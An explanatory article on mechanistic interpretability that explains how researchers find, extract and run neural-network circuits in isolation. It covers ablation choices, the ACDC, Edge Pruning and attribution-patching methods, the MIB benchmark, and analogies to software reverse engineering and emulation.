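# Extracting circuits from a trained neural network and running them in isolation

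## What does it mean to run part of a neural network on its own?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by studying its internal parts. People in the field often explain it by comparison with software. On the podcast AXRP, the researcher Neel Nanda started from the reverse engineering of a compiled program, where a person has only the machine instructions and wants to recover something like the source code. Most published claims are more modest and concern only part of a network. For instance, researchers might claim that a handful of components out of many thousands carry out one behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural noun. They call such a part a circuit.

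One way to test such a claim is to run these components without the rest of the network. If the claim is right, they should still produce the plural verb. The experimenter must first decide what counts as a part of a network and what to substitute for the outputs of the removed parts.

### The network as a graph

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. One can draw the calculation as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever the output of one component enters another.

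The researcher decides how large a component is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding circuits with provable guarantees, lists neurons, attention heads, positional embeddings and convolution filters as possible nodes, and says that the choice depends on the architecture and the level of detail the user wants. One network therefore has many possible graphs. An attention head is a single node in a graph of heads but many thousands of separate numbers in a graph of weights, so a circuit that looks tiny in one graph may look large in another.

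Much of the work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector begins the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It assigns a weight to each earlier position, combines vectors computed from those positions according to their weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately, passing its vector through a set of neurons and adding the result to the stream. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream at the final position into a raw score,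 or logit, for every token that could come next.

Given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher logit than "is". The logit difference, here the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", measures this behaviour as a single number, and a set of sentences with the same pattern serves as the task distribution. Circuit hypotheses have the form of this invented example: one attention head in a middle layer carries the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase, and two later MLP layers use that information to give "are" a higher logit than "is".

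### Circuits, masks and stand-ins

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses *G* for the full graph and *f*_G for the function the network computes. A circuit *C* is a subgraph of *G* with its own function, *f*_C, which comes from restricting the network to the components in *C*. Both functions accept the same inputs and return the same kind of output, so they can be compared. In practice, the researcher selects *C* with a mask, which is a list of on/off switches, one for each component or edge.

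The word "restricting" hides a decision, though. The residual stream is a sum, and when a term drops out of a sum no gap appears. The sum just has a different value. Leaving aside a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each component reads the stream, the stream in a cut-down model on input *x* is

*r*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) + Σ *c*ᵢ(*x*) + Σ *s*ⱼ

where *e*(*x*) is the vector for the input tokens, the *c*ᵢ(*x*) are the outputs of the components inside the circuit, and the *s*ⱼ are whatever the researcher has put in place of the components outside it. Leaving out a component always means choosing some *s*ⱼ, even if the choice is zero.

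Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Suppose a dataset has three sentences, and one of the numbers a head writes is 4 on the current sentence and 6 and 11 on the others. Zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, mean ablation with 7 (the average over the dataset), and resample ablation with 6 or 11 (the value from one of the other sentences). The choice of method can change what researchers conclude about a circuit. To run a circuit in isolation, researchers ablate everything outside it at once, so that only the circuit responds to the input. The circuit's components keep their trained weights, but their outputs may differ from those in the full model because they now read a stream that includes the replacement values.

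An isolated run is supposed to show that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour survives without the rest of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on the foundations of the field, describes this with a causal model that has three variables: the input, the output, and whether every connection outside the circuit has been severed. The circuit is sufficient if, with those connections severed, the inputs that belong to the behaviour still lead to the outputs that the behaviour prescribes. The paper adds that researchers look for a *minimal* sufficient circuit. This requirement is necessary because the whole network is trivially sufficient for everything it does.

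A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the circuit is removed. A circuit can easily be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. If two heads each carry the plural from "keys" to the end of the phrase, either may be sufficient (together with the later layers), so neither is necessary. A component that supplies a constant on which all later layers rely is necessary for nearly every behaviour but isn't sufficient for any.

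*Break It Down* (2023) tested both with a single mask. The researchers trained networks on rules that combine two simpler rules, which the paper calls subroutines. In one task, these were Inside and Contact, each a yes-or-no property of the input. To test sufficiency, they searched for a binary mask *m* over the trained weights *θ* such that *θ* ⊙ *m*, the weights with some set to zero, computes Inside and ignores Contact. They then inverted the mask, which deletes the weights it had kept and restores the others. If the network holds the two subroutines in separate places, the inverted version should lose Inside and keep Contact. A network that solves the joint rule without separating the subroutines should give some other pattern.

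*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori and Pavlick, 2023), which describes a software library for this sort of analysis, uses "subnetwork" for any subset of a model's weights or neurons and reserves "circuit" for a portion that performs some high-level function. Every mask yields a subnetwork, but it is only a hypothesis that the subnetwork is a circuit.

### Lifting a function out of a program

Software reverse engineers face a similar job and have good tools for it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) matches the parts of a neural network to the parts of a running program. The network's parameters correspond to the program binary, its architecture to the processor or virtual machine that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron (or a direction in activation space) to a variable. He credits Chelsea Voss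 and colleagues with the idea that weights resemble instructions and activations resemble memory. Each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so nobody can interpret a weight without knowing what the activations at both ends represent, just as nobody can interpret the line "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y are.

Olah concludes from this that modularity, the division of a system into small separate chunks, helps make the system understandable but matters less than many people expect. He thinks it is more important that the system's memory breaks down into meaningful variables. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he calls a program whose memory did not break down this way "terrifying". An extracted circuit is a smaller program, which is a real gain, but its memory can be as unlabelled as before.

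In December 2022 Nanda published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, his notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Program files run to hundreds of megabytes, and Yona thinks trying to decompile a whole one is a massive waste of time. The skill lies in finding the relevant code. For example, someone might want to get past the serial-number check in Photoshop. A wrong number brings up a warning window, which the program draws by calling a particular Windows function. They can set a breakpoint wherever the program makes that call, enter a wrong number, see which breakpoint triggers, and read off the chain of functions that led there. Sometimes the form of the code is enough to identify what it does. A large block of floating-point multiplication near the part that handles images, for instance, is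 very probably decompression.

The Photoshop trick is dynamic analysis, which means watching the program run. Static analysis means studying the binary without running it. In his notes, Nanda applies the distinction to networks, where static analysis means studying the weights and dynamic analysis means studying the model on various inputs. He was also surprised by how seldom full decompilation is the goal, and says the emphasis on locating the right part fits much of what he wants to do with networks.

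Emulation is a useful analogy for an isolated run, though neither text discusses it. An emulator is a program that imitates a processor. *Emulating Code with Unicorn* (2022), a white paper from the security company Trellix, explains why a malware analyst would use one. Once the analyst has found a function that decrypts the malware's hidden settings, extracting it and running it unchanged is quicker than working out the algorithm and rewriting it, or feeding data through a debugger by hand.

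To do so, the analyst loads the code into the emulator at the address where the reversing tool shows it. They map a range of memory for the stack, where functions keep their temporary values, and set the registers (the processor's small storage slots) that point to it. If the function takes arguments, they look at how the rest of the program calls it and put the arguments in the same places. Calls to outside libraries need stubs, which are simplified replacements. The stub for the routine that allocates memory, for example, can be a few lines that return the next free piece. Then the analyst sets the start and end points, runs the code, and reads the result out of memory. In a small example from the documentation of Unicorn Engine, the emulator in question, the user maps some memory, writes into it the four bytes that mean "subtract 23 from register R0", puts 123 in R0, and starts the emulator.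 R0 should end up holding 100.

Each step has a counterpart in a network.

| Running a function in an emulator | Running a circuit in isolation |
|---|---|
| Copy the function's instructions | Keep the trained weights of the circuit's components |
| Map memory for it to use | Keep a residual stream for the components to read from and add to |
| Set registers and arguments as the caller would | Supply the vectors with which the circuit starts, usually those of the input tokens |
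| Stub the calls to outside code | Ablate the components outside the circuit |
| Feed inputs and run | Run the circuit on the task distribution |
| Read back the result | Read the logits, or the activation of a chosen component |

The row about stubs is the weakest comparison. A stub for a memory routine does a rough version of the routine's job, and its output depends on the caller's request. The replacement for an ablated component does none of the component's job, because it doesn't depend on the input. Ablation is therefore a very crude stub, suited to parts of the network that contribute nothing to the behaviour. The researcher wants to find out whether the parts outside the circuit are like that.

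The white paper recommends emulation because it lets the analyst use the decryption function without understanding the algorithm. Similarly, running a circuit on its own can show where a behaviour can come from, but researchers still have to work out what the computation is.

### Where the comparison fails

A compiled function usually has an interface that specifies its arguments, its return value, and where both go. Florian Magin, a reverse engineer who replied to Nanda's notes, pointed out that compilers typically save space by keeping a function in one place instead of copying it wherever the program needs it. He expected that this would most likely not be true of a neural network. A circuit in a transformer shares the residual stream with the rest of the model. Its head in layer 5 receives the sum of the token's own vector and everything that layers 1 to 4 have written at that position,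 and has to extract the plural from that sum because it isn't passed as a separate argument.

Reverse engineers have a way to run code whose interface they don't know. *Micro Execution* (Godefroid, 2014) describes MicroX, a Microsoft tool that starts running a program at any point the user picks and identifies the inputs as it runs. When the code reads an unset function argument, MicroX treats it as an input and generates a value. If the code then uses that value as an address, MicroX generates the contents of the address too. On a toy function that takes a pointer and reads one character through it, the tool finds two inputs, five bytes in total. The same method would be useless on an ordinary dense transformer, because nearly every component reads nearly every number in the residual stream, so the list of inputs would be the whole stream.

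Yona sees this as part of a larger difference, labeled the "big disanalogy" in Nanda's notes. Software represents its inputs in standard and well-known ways (an image has a height and a width), while finding the representations in a network takes a lot of effort. Olah makes a related point about memory layout. Most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing each, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so someone who knows exactly which neurons a circuit reads may still not know what it reads from them.

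The comparison's other failure is more dangerous because it gives no warning. An emulator often stops when something is missing. According to *Unicorn Backend*, a documentation page for MIT Lincoln Laboratory's SmallWorld toolkit, any access to unmapped memory raises an exception that shows whether the code was trying to read data, write data or fetch an instruction. This makes omissions easy to find, and SmallWorld's working method relies on it. The user starts with a script that assumes almost nothing about the code, runs it, collects hints about what is missing or wrong, improves the script, and repeats until it is stable.

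A neural network does not crash when part of it is removed. Every component accepts any vector of the right length, including all zeros, and outputs another vector. A model with half of its heads ablated will still return a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and its answer may even be right for a bad reason. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, suppose that the researcher uses mean ablation with averages from a dataset in which most subjects are plural. Those averages may then push the output towards "are" whatever the input is. The circuit will do very well on sentences with plural subjects, but it would do just as well if the head that supposedly carries the plural did nothing. The researcher would discover the problem only by testing sentences with singular subjects.

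Andrade (2025) encountered a mild form of this problem when extracting circuits from an image classifier, one for each category. Pruning can shift the overall level of activation in the circuit that remains. The circuit still runs and may still distinguish its category from the others, but its scores are centred on the wrong baseline. To correct this, Andrade retrained one number in each circuit, the bias of its output unit. The circuits then averaged 47.5 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 52.3 per cent for the unpruned network.

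An emulator can be made to keep running when inputs are missing, as a network does, but then someone has to choose what replaces them. MicroX prevents the crash that missing memory would cause by supplying zeros, which Godefroid recommends for debugging, random values, or values from a dump, which is a snapshot of a real running process's memory. Supplying zeros corresponds to zero ablation. Using a dump is close to resample ablation, since both use values that the full system produced on another occasion. Mean ablation has no counterpart, because the average of two memory addresses is the address of something unrelated. In a trial on 13 Windows library functions, with a minute for each, MicroX made a little over 300 runs, of which 14 ended in a crash.

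Those crashes are bugs only if a real caller could pass such inputs. Godefroid warns that running a fragment on invented values can produce behaviour that could not occur in the actual program. It can also hide a real bug. If a real caller sometimes passes an empty pointer, the function will crash in use, but MicroX may supply memory at that address and continue running.

Both errors have counterparts in neural networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines a network's reachable activations as the combinations of internal values that inputs from a given domain can produce. A researcher's stand-ins may fall outside that set. This can happen even when each stand-in is realistic on its own, if no single input produces them all together. The circuit then runs in a state that the full model never enters, and a good or bad result might depend on that state.

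### Three things called isolation

So far, "running a circuit on its own" has mostly meant masking inside the full model. The whole network stays loaded with its trained weights unchanged, and a mask determines which outputs pass through and which are replaced with substitute values. Lepori and Pavlick, for example, freeze the weights and optimise only the mask. The circuit is isolated in the sense that nothing else responds to the input. Because the other components are still there, it is easy to put one back and see what changes.

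Isolation can also mean building a separate, smaller network out of the kept parts. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) breaks up image networks into sparse subnetworks, each of which computes the activations of one chosen feature and can stand as its own network. Under zero or mean ablation, moving from a mask to a separate network need not change anything, because the stand-ins are constants that can be folded into the new network's biases. Resample ablation doesn't allow this, because its stand-ins vary from run to run. Retraining does make a real difference. Andrade's one number per circuit is a small adjustment and easy to defend, but the more of the extracted network someone retrains, the more likely it is that the new training, and not the original network, accounts for its success.

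In the remaining sense, a person rewrites the circuit by hand, like the malware analyst who works out the decryption algorithm and programs it from scratch. *Curve Circuits*, a study of the neurons that detect curves in an image network, includes an "artificial artificial neural network" whose weights the researchers set themselves. Because it uses none of the original weights, its success is evidence that the researchers understood the algorithm, but only indirect evidence about the original network.

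Some recent work is hard to place under any of these. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) converts every block of a pretrained attention network into a logic circuit of fixed gates and wires, which then runs in place of the network. The conversion works backwards from the output, and after each replacement the part that is still a neural network adapts to the gates already in place. The resulting circuit contains no trained weights, but no person wrote it either. According to the paper, a small circuit of this kind has to match the network only over the range of features that the data reach, so its behavior on combinations of inputs outside that range is unconstrained.

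## How is a circuit found and cut out?

Researchers cannot test every possible circuit. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model used in much of this research, has about 32,000 edges in a graph of its attention heads and MLPs, and therefore about 2^32,000 possible circuits. Researchers narrow the problem to one behaviour, then search a tiny fraction of the candidates.

### From a behaviour to a graph

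*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that earlier studies had followed by hand. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric that measures it. They then decide how large the components should be, which determines the graph, and remove as much of the graph as they can while preserving performance on the metric. Most repeat these steps several times, with slightly different data or components, before they are satisfied.

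One example is a study of how GPT-2 Small handles dates. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with 18 or a larger number rather than 17 or below. The dataset consists of many such sentences, and the metric is the probability of the valid endings minus the probability of the invalid ones.

Each sentence also needs a corrupted partner, in which the behaviour is not expected. Here the partner's first year ends in 01, so nearly any ending is valid. When the search removes an edge, the receiving component gets the value that the edge carries on the partner sentence. This is resample ablation with a hand-picked partner, and the choice of partner does much to define the task. If the partner swaps one name for a random name, for example, the circuit is for preferring the right name to a random one, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from simply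 producing the right name. Writing good pairs is also slow, and according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for circuit analysis, this practical bottleneck has kept most circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

Conmy and colleagues split each attention head into four nodes in the graph. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, the value is what it copies from them, and the output is what it writes to the residual stream. An edge can therefore show that an MLP in layer 2 affects which positions a head in layer 6 attends to, rather than what it copies from them.

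### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues proposed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates a search that researchers used to do by hand. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it removes the incoming edges one at a time. After each removal, it runs the dataset through what remains and compares the predictions with those of the full model. If the removal barely changes the predictions, ACDC leaves the edge out permanently, and otherwise it restores the edge.

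The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Write *G* for the full model, *H* for the circuit as it currently stands and *H*′ for the same circuit without the edge under test. ACDC removes the edge if

*D*(*G* ‖ *H*′) − *D*(*G* ‖ *H*) < *τ*

where *D* is the average divergence over the dataset and *τ* is a threshold that the researcher sets. Suppose that *τ* is 0.05 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.10. If removing an edge from an early MLP raises this to 0.12, the edge goes. If removing an edge from the head that carries the plural then raises it to 0.60, that edge stays. A larger *τ* gives a smaller and less faithful circuit.

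Each test starts from the current circuit, so many removals that each look harmless can add up to a large loss. The order of the tests can also affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues found in one of their tasks. If two heads carry the same information, removing one has little effect, but the other then becomes necessary, so the circuit keeps whichever head was tested later.

On the dates task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier manual study had also found. It also recovered all five types of component in the manual circuit. This is good evidence that an automated search can find what a manual one finds, but weaker evidence that either finds the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues warn that manual circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones, so they aren't a reliable standard for checking the automated results.

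ACDC also tends to miss components that push against the right answer. Several manual studies had found such components, and an accurate description of the model must include them. Removing one raises the logit difference, so a search that aims to keep the logit difference high will delete it. When Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence instead, ACDC recovered these components only at very small thresholds.

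The most serious practical problem with ACDC is that it is slow, because it has to test every edge separately. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed it on a single H100 GPU, a chip for AI data centres. One run on GPT-2 Small took over five hours with 200 examples and more than eleven with 400. The study's larger model, CodeLlama-13B, has 3.9 million edges.

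### Learning all the switches together

A learned mask replaces this long series of separate decisions with a single optimisation. The weights stay frozen, as they do in Lepori and Pavlick's NeuroSurgeon library, and gradient descent adjusts only the mask. The objective has the form

*L*(*m*) = *L*_task(*m*) + *λ*|*m*|

where *m* is the mask, |*m*| is the number of switches that are on, and *L*_task is low when the masked network performs the behaviour. The number *λ* sets the price of a component. If keeping an edge lowers the task loss by less than *λ*, the mask does better without it.

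*L*_task can measure either how well the circuit predicts the right answer, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), or how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. If the model makes mistakes, a mask trained on right answers can lower its loss by deleting whatever causes them. The resulting circuit will perform better than the model, but it will be a less accurate description of the model because it leaves out the source of those mistakes.

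Subnetwork probing, an early method of this kind, was designed to find a part of a language model from which a simple classifier could still read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to find circuits by removing the classifier, training the mask on the KL divergence from the full model, and replacing masked components with corrupted activations instead of zeros. The adapted method did about as well as ACDC on some tasks, but it could also fit circuits in networks whose trained weights had been reset, where there should have been none.

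Training a mask involves a technical difficulty. Gradient descent uses the change in the loss when a parameter moves slightly, and an on/off switch cannot move slightly. The usual solution is to turn each switch into a dial *z* that runs from 0 to 1. If an edge carries *y* on the original sentence and *ỹ* on its corrupted partner, the component at the receiving end gets

*zy* + (1 − *z*)*ỹ*

which is the original value when *z* is 1, the corrupted value when *z* is 0, and a blend in between. The blends create a new problem, since training could leave thousands of dials near 0.4. Rounding them all to 0 at the end would produce a circuit that nobody had trained or tested.

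Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, deals with this by adding noise and clipping. At each training step, the program draws a random number for every switch and combines it with the switch's learned parameter to give a value *s* between 0 and 1. It stretches this range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Any *s* below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and any *s* above 11/12 becomes exactly 1, so switches are fully on or fully off for much of training. Raising the learned parameter makes the switch more likely to be on. Because this probability changes smoothly, gradient descent can work with it, and the expected number of active switches can replace the count |*m*|. After training, the program fixes each switch as on or off using a threshold such as 0.5.

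Earlier mask methods had switched off whole components. Edge Pruning switches off the connections between them, so two components that read from the same stream can receive different versions of it. An ordinary residual stream cannot support this, because it is one running sum for everybody. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore kept a list of all earlier outputs and built a separate sum for each reader:

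*y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ( Σⱼ [ *z*ⱼᵢ*y*ⱼ + (1 − *z*ⱼᵢ)*ỹ*ⱼ ] )

where *f*ᵢ is the function of component *i* and the sum covers every component *j* before it. The list takes up a lot of memory. They also replaced the fixed price *λ* with a target size that becomes stricter during training, and adjusted the penalty automatically to keep the circuit near the target. With edge switches alone, training had trouble reaching very small circuits, so they gave each component a switch of its own that could cut all its outgoing edges at once.

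### What Edge Pruning found

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge. They found the circuits on one set of sentences and tested them on another, which earlier work had not done. One task was indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

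On a version of this task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that left out 98.8 per cent of GPT-2 Small's edges and matched the full model as closely as an ACDC circuit that left out 96.8 per cent. The ACDC circuit had more than 2.65 times as many edges. On two simpler tasks the methods performed similarly, and Edge Pruning did better only for very small circuits.

With 200 training examples and circuits fixed at 3.4 per cent of the edges, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Choosing between the two names at random gives about 0.69. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and EAP took 21 seconds. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning took 51 minutes, because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed. EAP took more than three hours and did no better than with 200.

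Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on networks whose true circuits are known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the true circuit is available for comparison. Edge Pruning recovered every edge of the circuits for two such programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes the proportion of *x*'s so far. This check was necessary, but it doesn't distinguish Edge Pruning from ACDC, which had also recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zero ablation, as Bhaskar and colleagues did here.

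The most ambitious test was on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and used Boolean problems such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". The researchers extracted one circuit for prompts that gave only an instruction and another for prompts with three worked examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction (%) | Accuracy with worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
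| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Edges common to both | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

Each circuit has less than 0.04 per cent of the edges and comes within three points of the full model's accuracy on its own type of prompt. The overlap between the two circuits is about 1,700 times what chance would produce, and Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much of the same machinery in both settings. The accuracy figures slightly overstate how closely the circuits match the model. On its own type of prompt, the instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 90 per cent of the time, so it must get some problems right that the model gets wrong, and vice versa. Finding these circuits took 32 H100 GPUs. They are still hard to understand, and the researchers managed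 to examine only a small region by hand.

Researchers follow the same workflow for image networks, but with a different target. The feature-preserving circuits described earlier end at one chosen feature, so the search is for a circuit that preserves that feature's activations. Andrade's circuits each run to the output for one category, so their accuracy can be compared with that of the whole classifier. They lose about five percentage points, which is more than the Code Llama circuits lose, but the two tests are very different because Andrade's circuits have to recognise new photographs and the Code Llama circuits handle a single type of logic puzzle.

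### Which methods lead now?

Since Edge Pruning, much of the competition has come from methods that score every edge or component with gradients and keep the highest scorers. The basic version, attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation *n*(*x*) with its value on the corrupted sentence *x̃* as

(*n*(*x̃*) − *n*(*x*)) · ∂*L*/∂*n*

where *L* is the metric. If an activation would go from 4 to 6 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score the whole network. The estimate assumes that the metric responds in a straight line, however, and a real replacement is often large enough for the line to bend. For one head in the indirect-object circuit, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports an estimate 4.4 times too small. Adding a second-order term, which takes account of the bend, raised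 the overlap with the true five most important heads on the dates task from 70.1 to 83.2 per cent.

RelP (relevance patching) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back through a network (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, *RelP*, 2025). The backward pass treats some quantities as constants, such as the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream. RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of actual replacements, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller.

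A good estimate for each component doesn't guarantee a good circuit, so Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark, MIB, that scores the circuits themselves. They define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in terms of its outputs:

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model −4 and the circuit 2, then *f* is 6/8, or 0.75. The benchmark measures this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it, and plots *f* against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, so 0 is best.

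In the original comparison, the best method on average was a version of EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input. Its CMD on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Testing every edge with a real replacement was not always better. It scored 0.02 on that task in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, a much newer small model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because it judges each edge separately.

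*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that judging components separately can be badly misleading. In GPT-2 Small, one group of heads normally supplies the name in the indirect-object task, and a backup group takes over if the main heads fail. Scored on their own, the main heads got 0.14 and the backups 0.74, because removing the main heads activates the backups. When the researchers held later components at their normal values so that they could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

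Methods that combine scores or learn them jointly have since outperformed earlier ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on MIB with eight new methods. The method that did best on CPR averaged three kinds of gradient score with the results of an Edge Pruning run started from gradient scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the previous best method, and both had a CMD of 0.03.

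*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a mask-learning method of the same name, which led the official leaderboard by September 2026. Its average CPR on the hidden test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method has no size penalty. At each training step, it draws a random budget *k*, keeps roughly the *k* components with the highest learned scores, and adjusts the scores to improve performance at that budget. This produces a ranking from which a researcher can cut a circuit of any size, with each smaller circuit contained in the larger ones.

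A circuit that matched the full model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so any higher figure comes from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. They can do so by leaving out components that suppress the right answer. Such circuits help show what supports a behaviour, but they describe the model poorly, and the mismatch counts as an error under CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that their own method, JuntaLearner, beats Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits on CMD by learning from the effects of whole sets of components. They tested it on MIB's public data, and their result dates only from October 2026.

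Both measures also give very little weight to small circuits. Circuits containing more than half the network take up half the horizontal axis, while those containing up to 1 per cent take up only a hundredth of the axis. The 68-edge circuit for dates, at about 0.2 per cent of the network, would hardly affect either score. Arora, Acharya and colleagues make the same criticism of CPR and propose using a logarithmic scale instead, as do Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

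So no single method leads in late 2026. Matryoshka Attribution is far ahead on CPR, but JuntaLearner is recently claimed to do better on CMD. RelP is a strong choice when there is time for only one backward pass. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it did best on MIB among the attribution methods they compared. The ranking also changes under other measures. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) credits the best reported results to DiscoGP, which can prune edges and individual weights together. *IBCircuit* (2026) compares methods by how well they recover circuits found by hand, and reports that its own method wins on indirect objects but loses on dates to ACDC, which was by then three years old.

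### How large should a component be?

All these results depend on the choice of component. A circuit of whole heads can be small enough to draw on a page, but it doesn't show how each head works. For example, it may show that a head carries the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase, but not how the head recognises a plural. A circuit of neurons leaves less hidden inside each part, but has many more parts to understand.

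Comparing circuits made of whole components with circuits made of edges requires a common measure of size. MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as the corresponding fraction of them. Circuits made of whole components do poorly by this measure, because keeping a head for one important connection adds all its other outgoing edges to the circuit's size. With integrated gradients, they scored a CMD of 0.27 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.03 for circuits made of edges.

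The number of neurons in a circuit also depends on which values in an MLP the researcher treats as neurons. An MLP expands its input vector into a longer list of values, applies a non-linear function to each, and then mixes the results into an output vector for the residual stream. Earlier studies often treated the numbers in the output vector as the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the values before the mixing and found circuits about 100 times smaller for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They think this is because the non-linear function acts on each value separately, which encourages the network to give each one a distinct role, while the mixing spreads every neuron over the whole output vector.

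With RelP as the scoring method, about 200 such neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two nodes. It excludes attention heads, so it doesn't cover everything needed to choose the verb.

This result weakens one argument for building circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that around 100 features accounted for most of the agreement behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons were necessary for half of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that much of this sort of gap comes from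 reading the neurons in the wrong place and scoring them badly. Circuits built from features also need error terms, because the autoencoder does not reproduce the original activation exactly. In Pythia-70M, removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance.

A search can also cover components of several sizes at once. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes masks for components from whole blocks to single neurons, so the search can discard an entire block if nothing in it matters and select individual neurons from the blocks that matter.

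## What should replace the parts that are left out?

Suppose that a network computes

*y* = ReLU(*x* + *z* − 1)

where ReLU is a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Someone proposes a circuit that keeps *x* and drops *z*. On every input in the task distribution *z* is 1, so the full network outputs 1 when *x* is 1 and 0 when *x* is 0. On broad data *z* is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. How much of the difference between the two outputs survives depends on the stand-in for *z*:

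| Stand-in for *z* | Output when *x* = 1 | Output when *x* = 0 | Difference that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean over the task | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Mean over broad data | 0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| Random value from broad data | 1 in a quarter of runs, otherwise 0 | 0 | 25% on average, but all or nothing in any one run |

The circuit and the task are the same in every row, and every result is correct. On task inputs, *z* always lifts *x* over the threshold. Replacing *z* with its task mean provides the full lift, replacing it with zero provides none, and replacing it with the broad mean provides a quarter. Whether the circuit is sufficient therefore depends on whether the researcher counts the lift as part of the behaviour or part of the background.

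The last two rows agree only because ReLU is a straight line over the relevant range. If the network subtracted 1.5 instead of 1, the full difference would be 0.5. The broad mean would preserve none of it, because 1 + 0.25 − 1.5 is negative, while resampling would still preserve a quarter on average. Even in the original example, the broad mean makes the circuit output 0.25 whenever *x* is 1, a value the full network never outputs when *x* and *z* are each 0 or 1.

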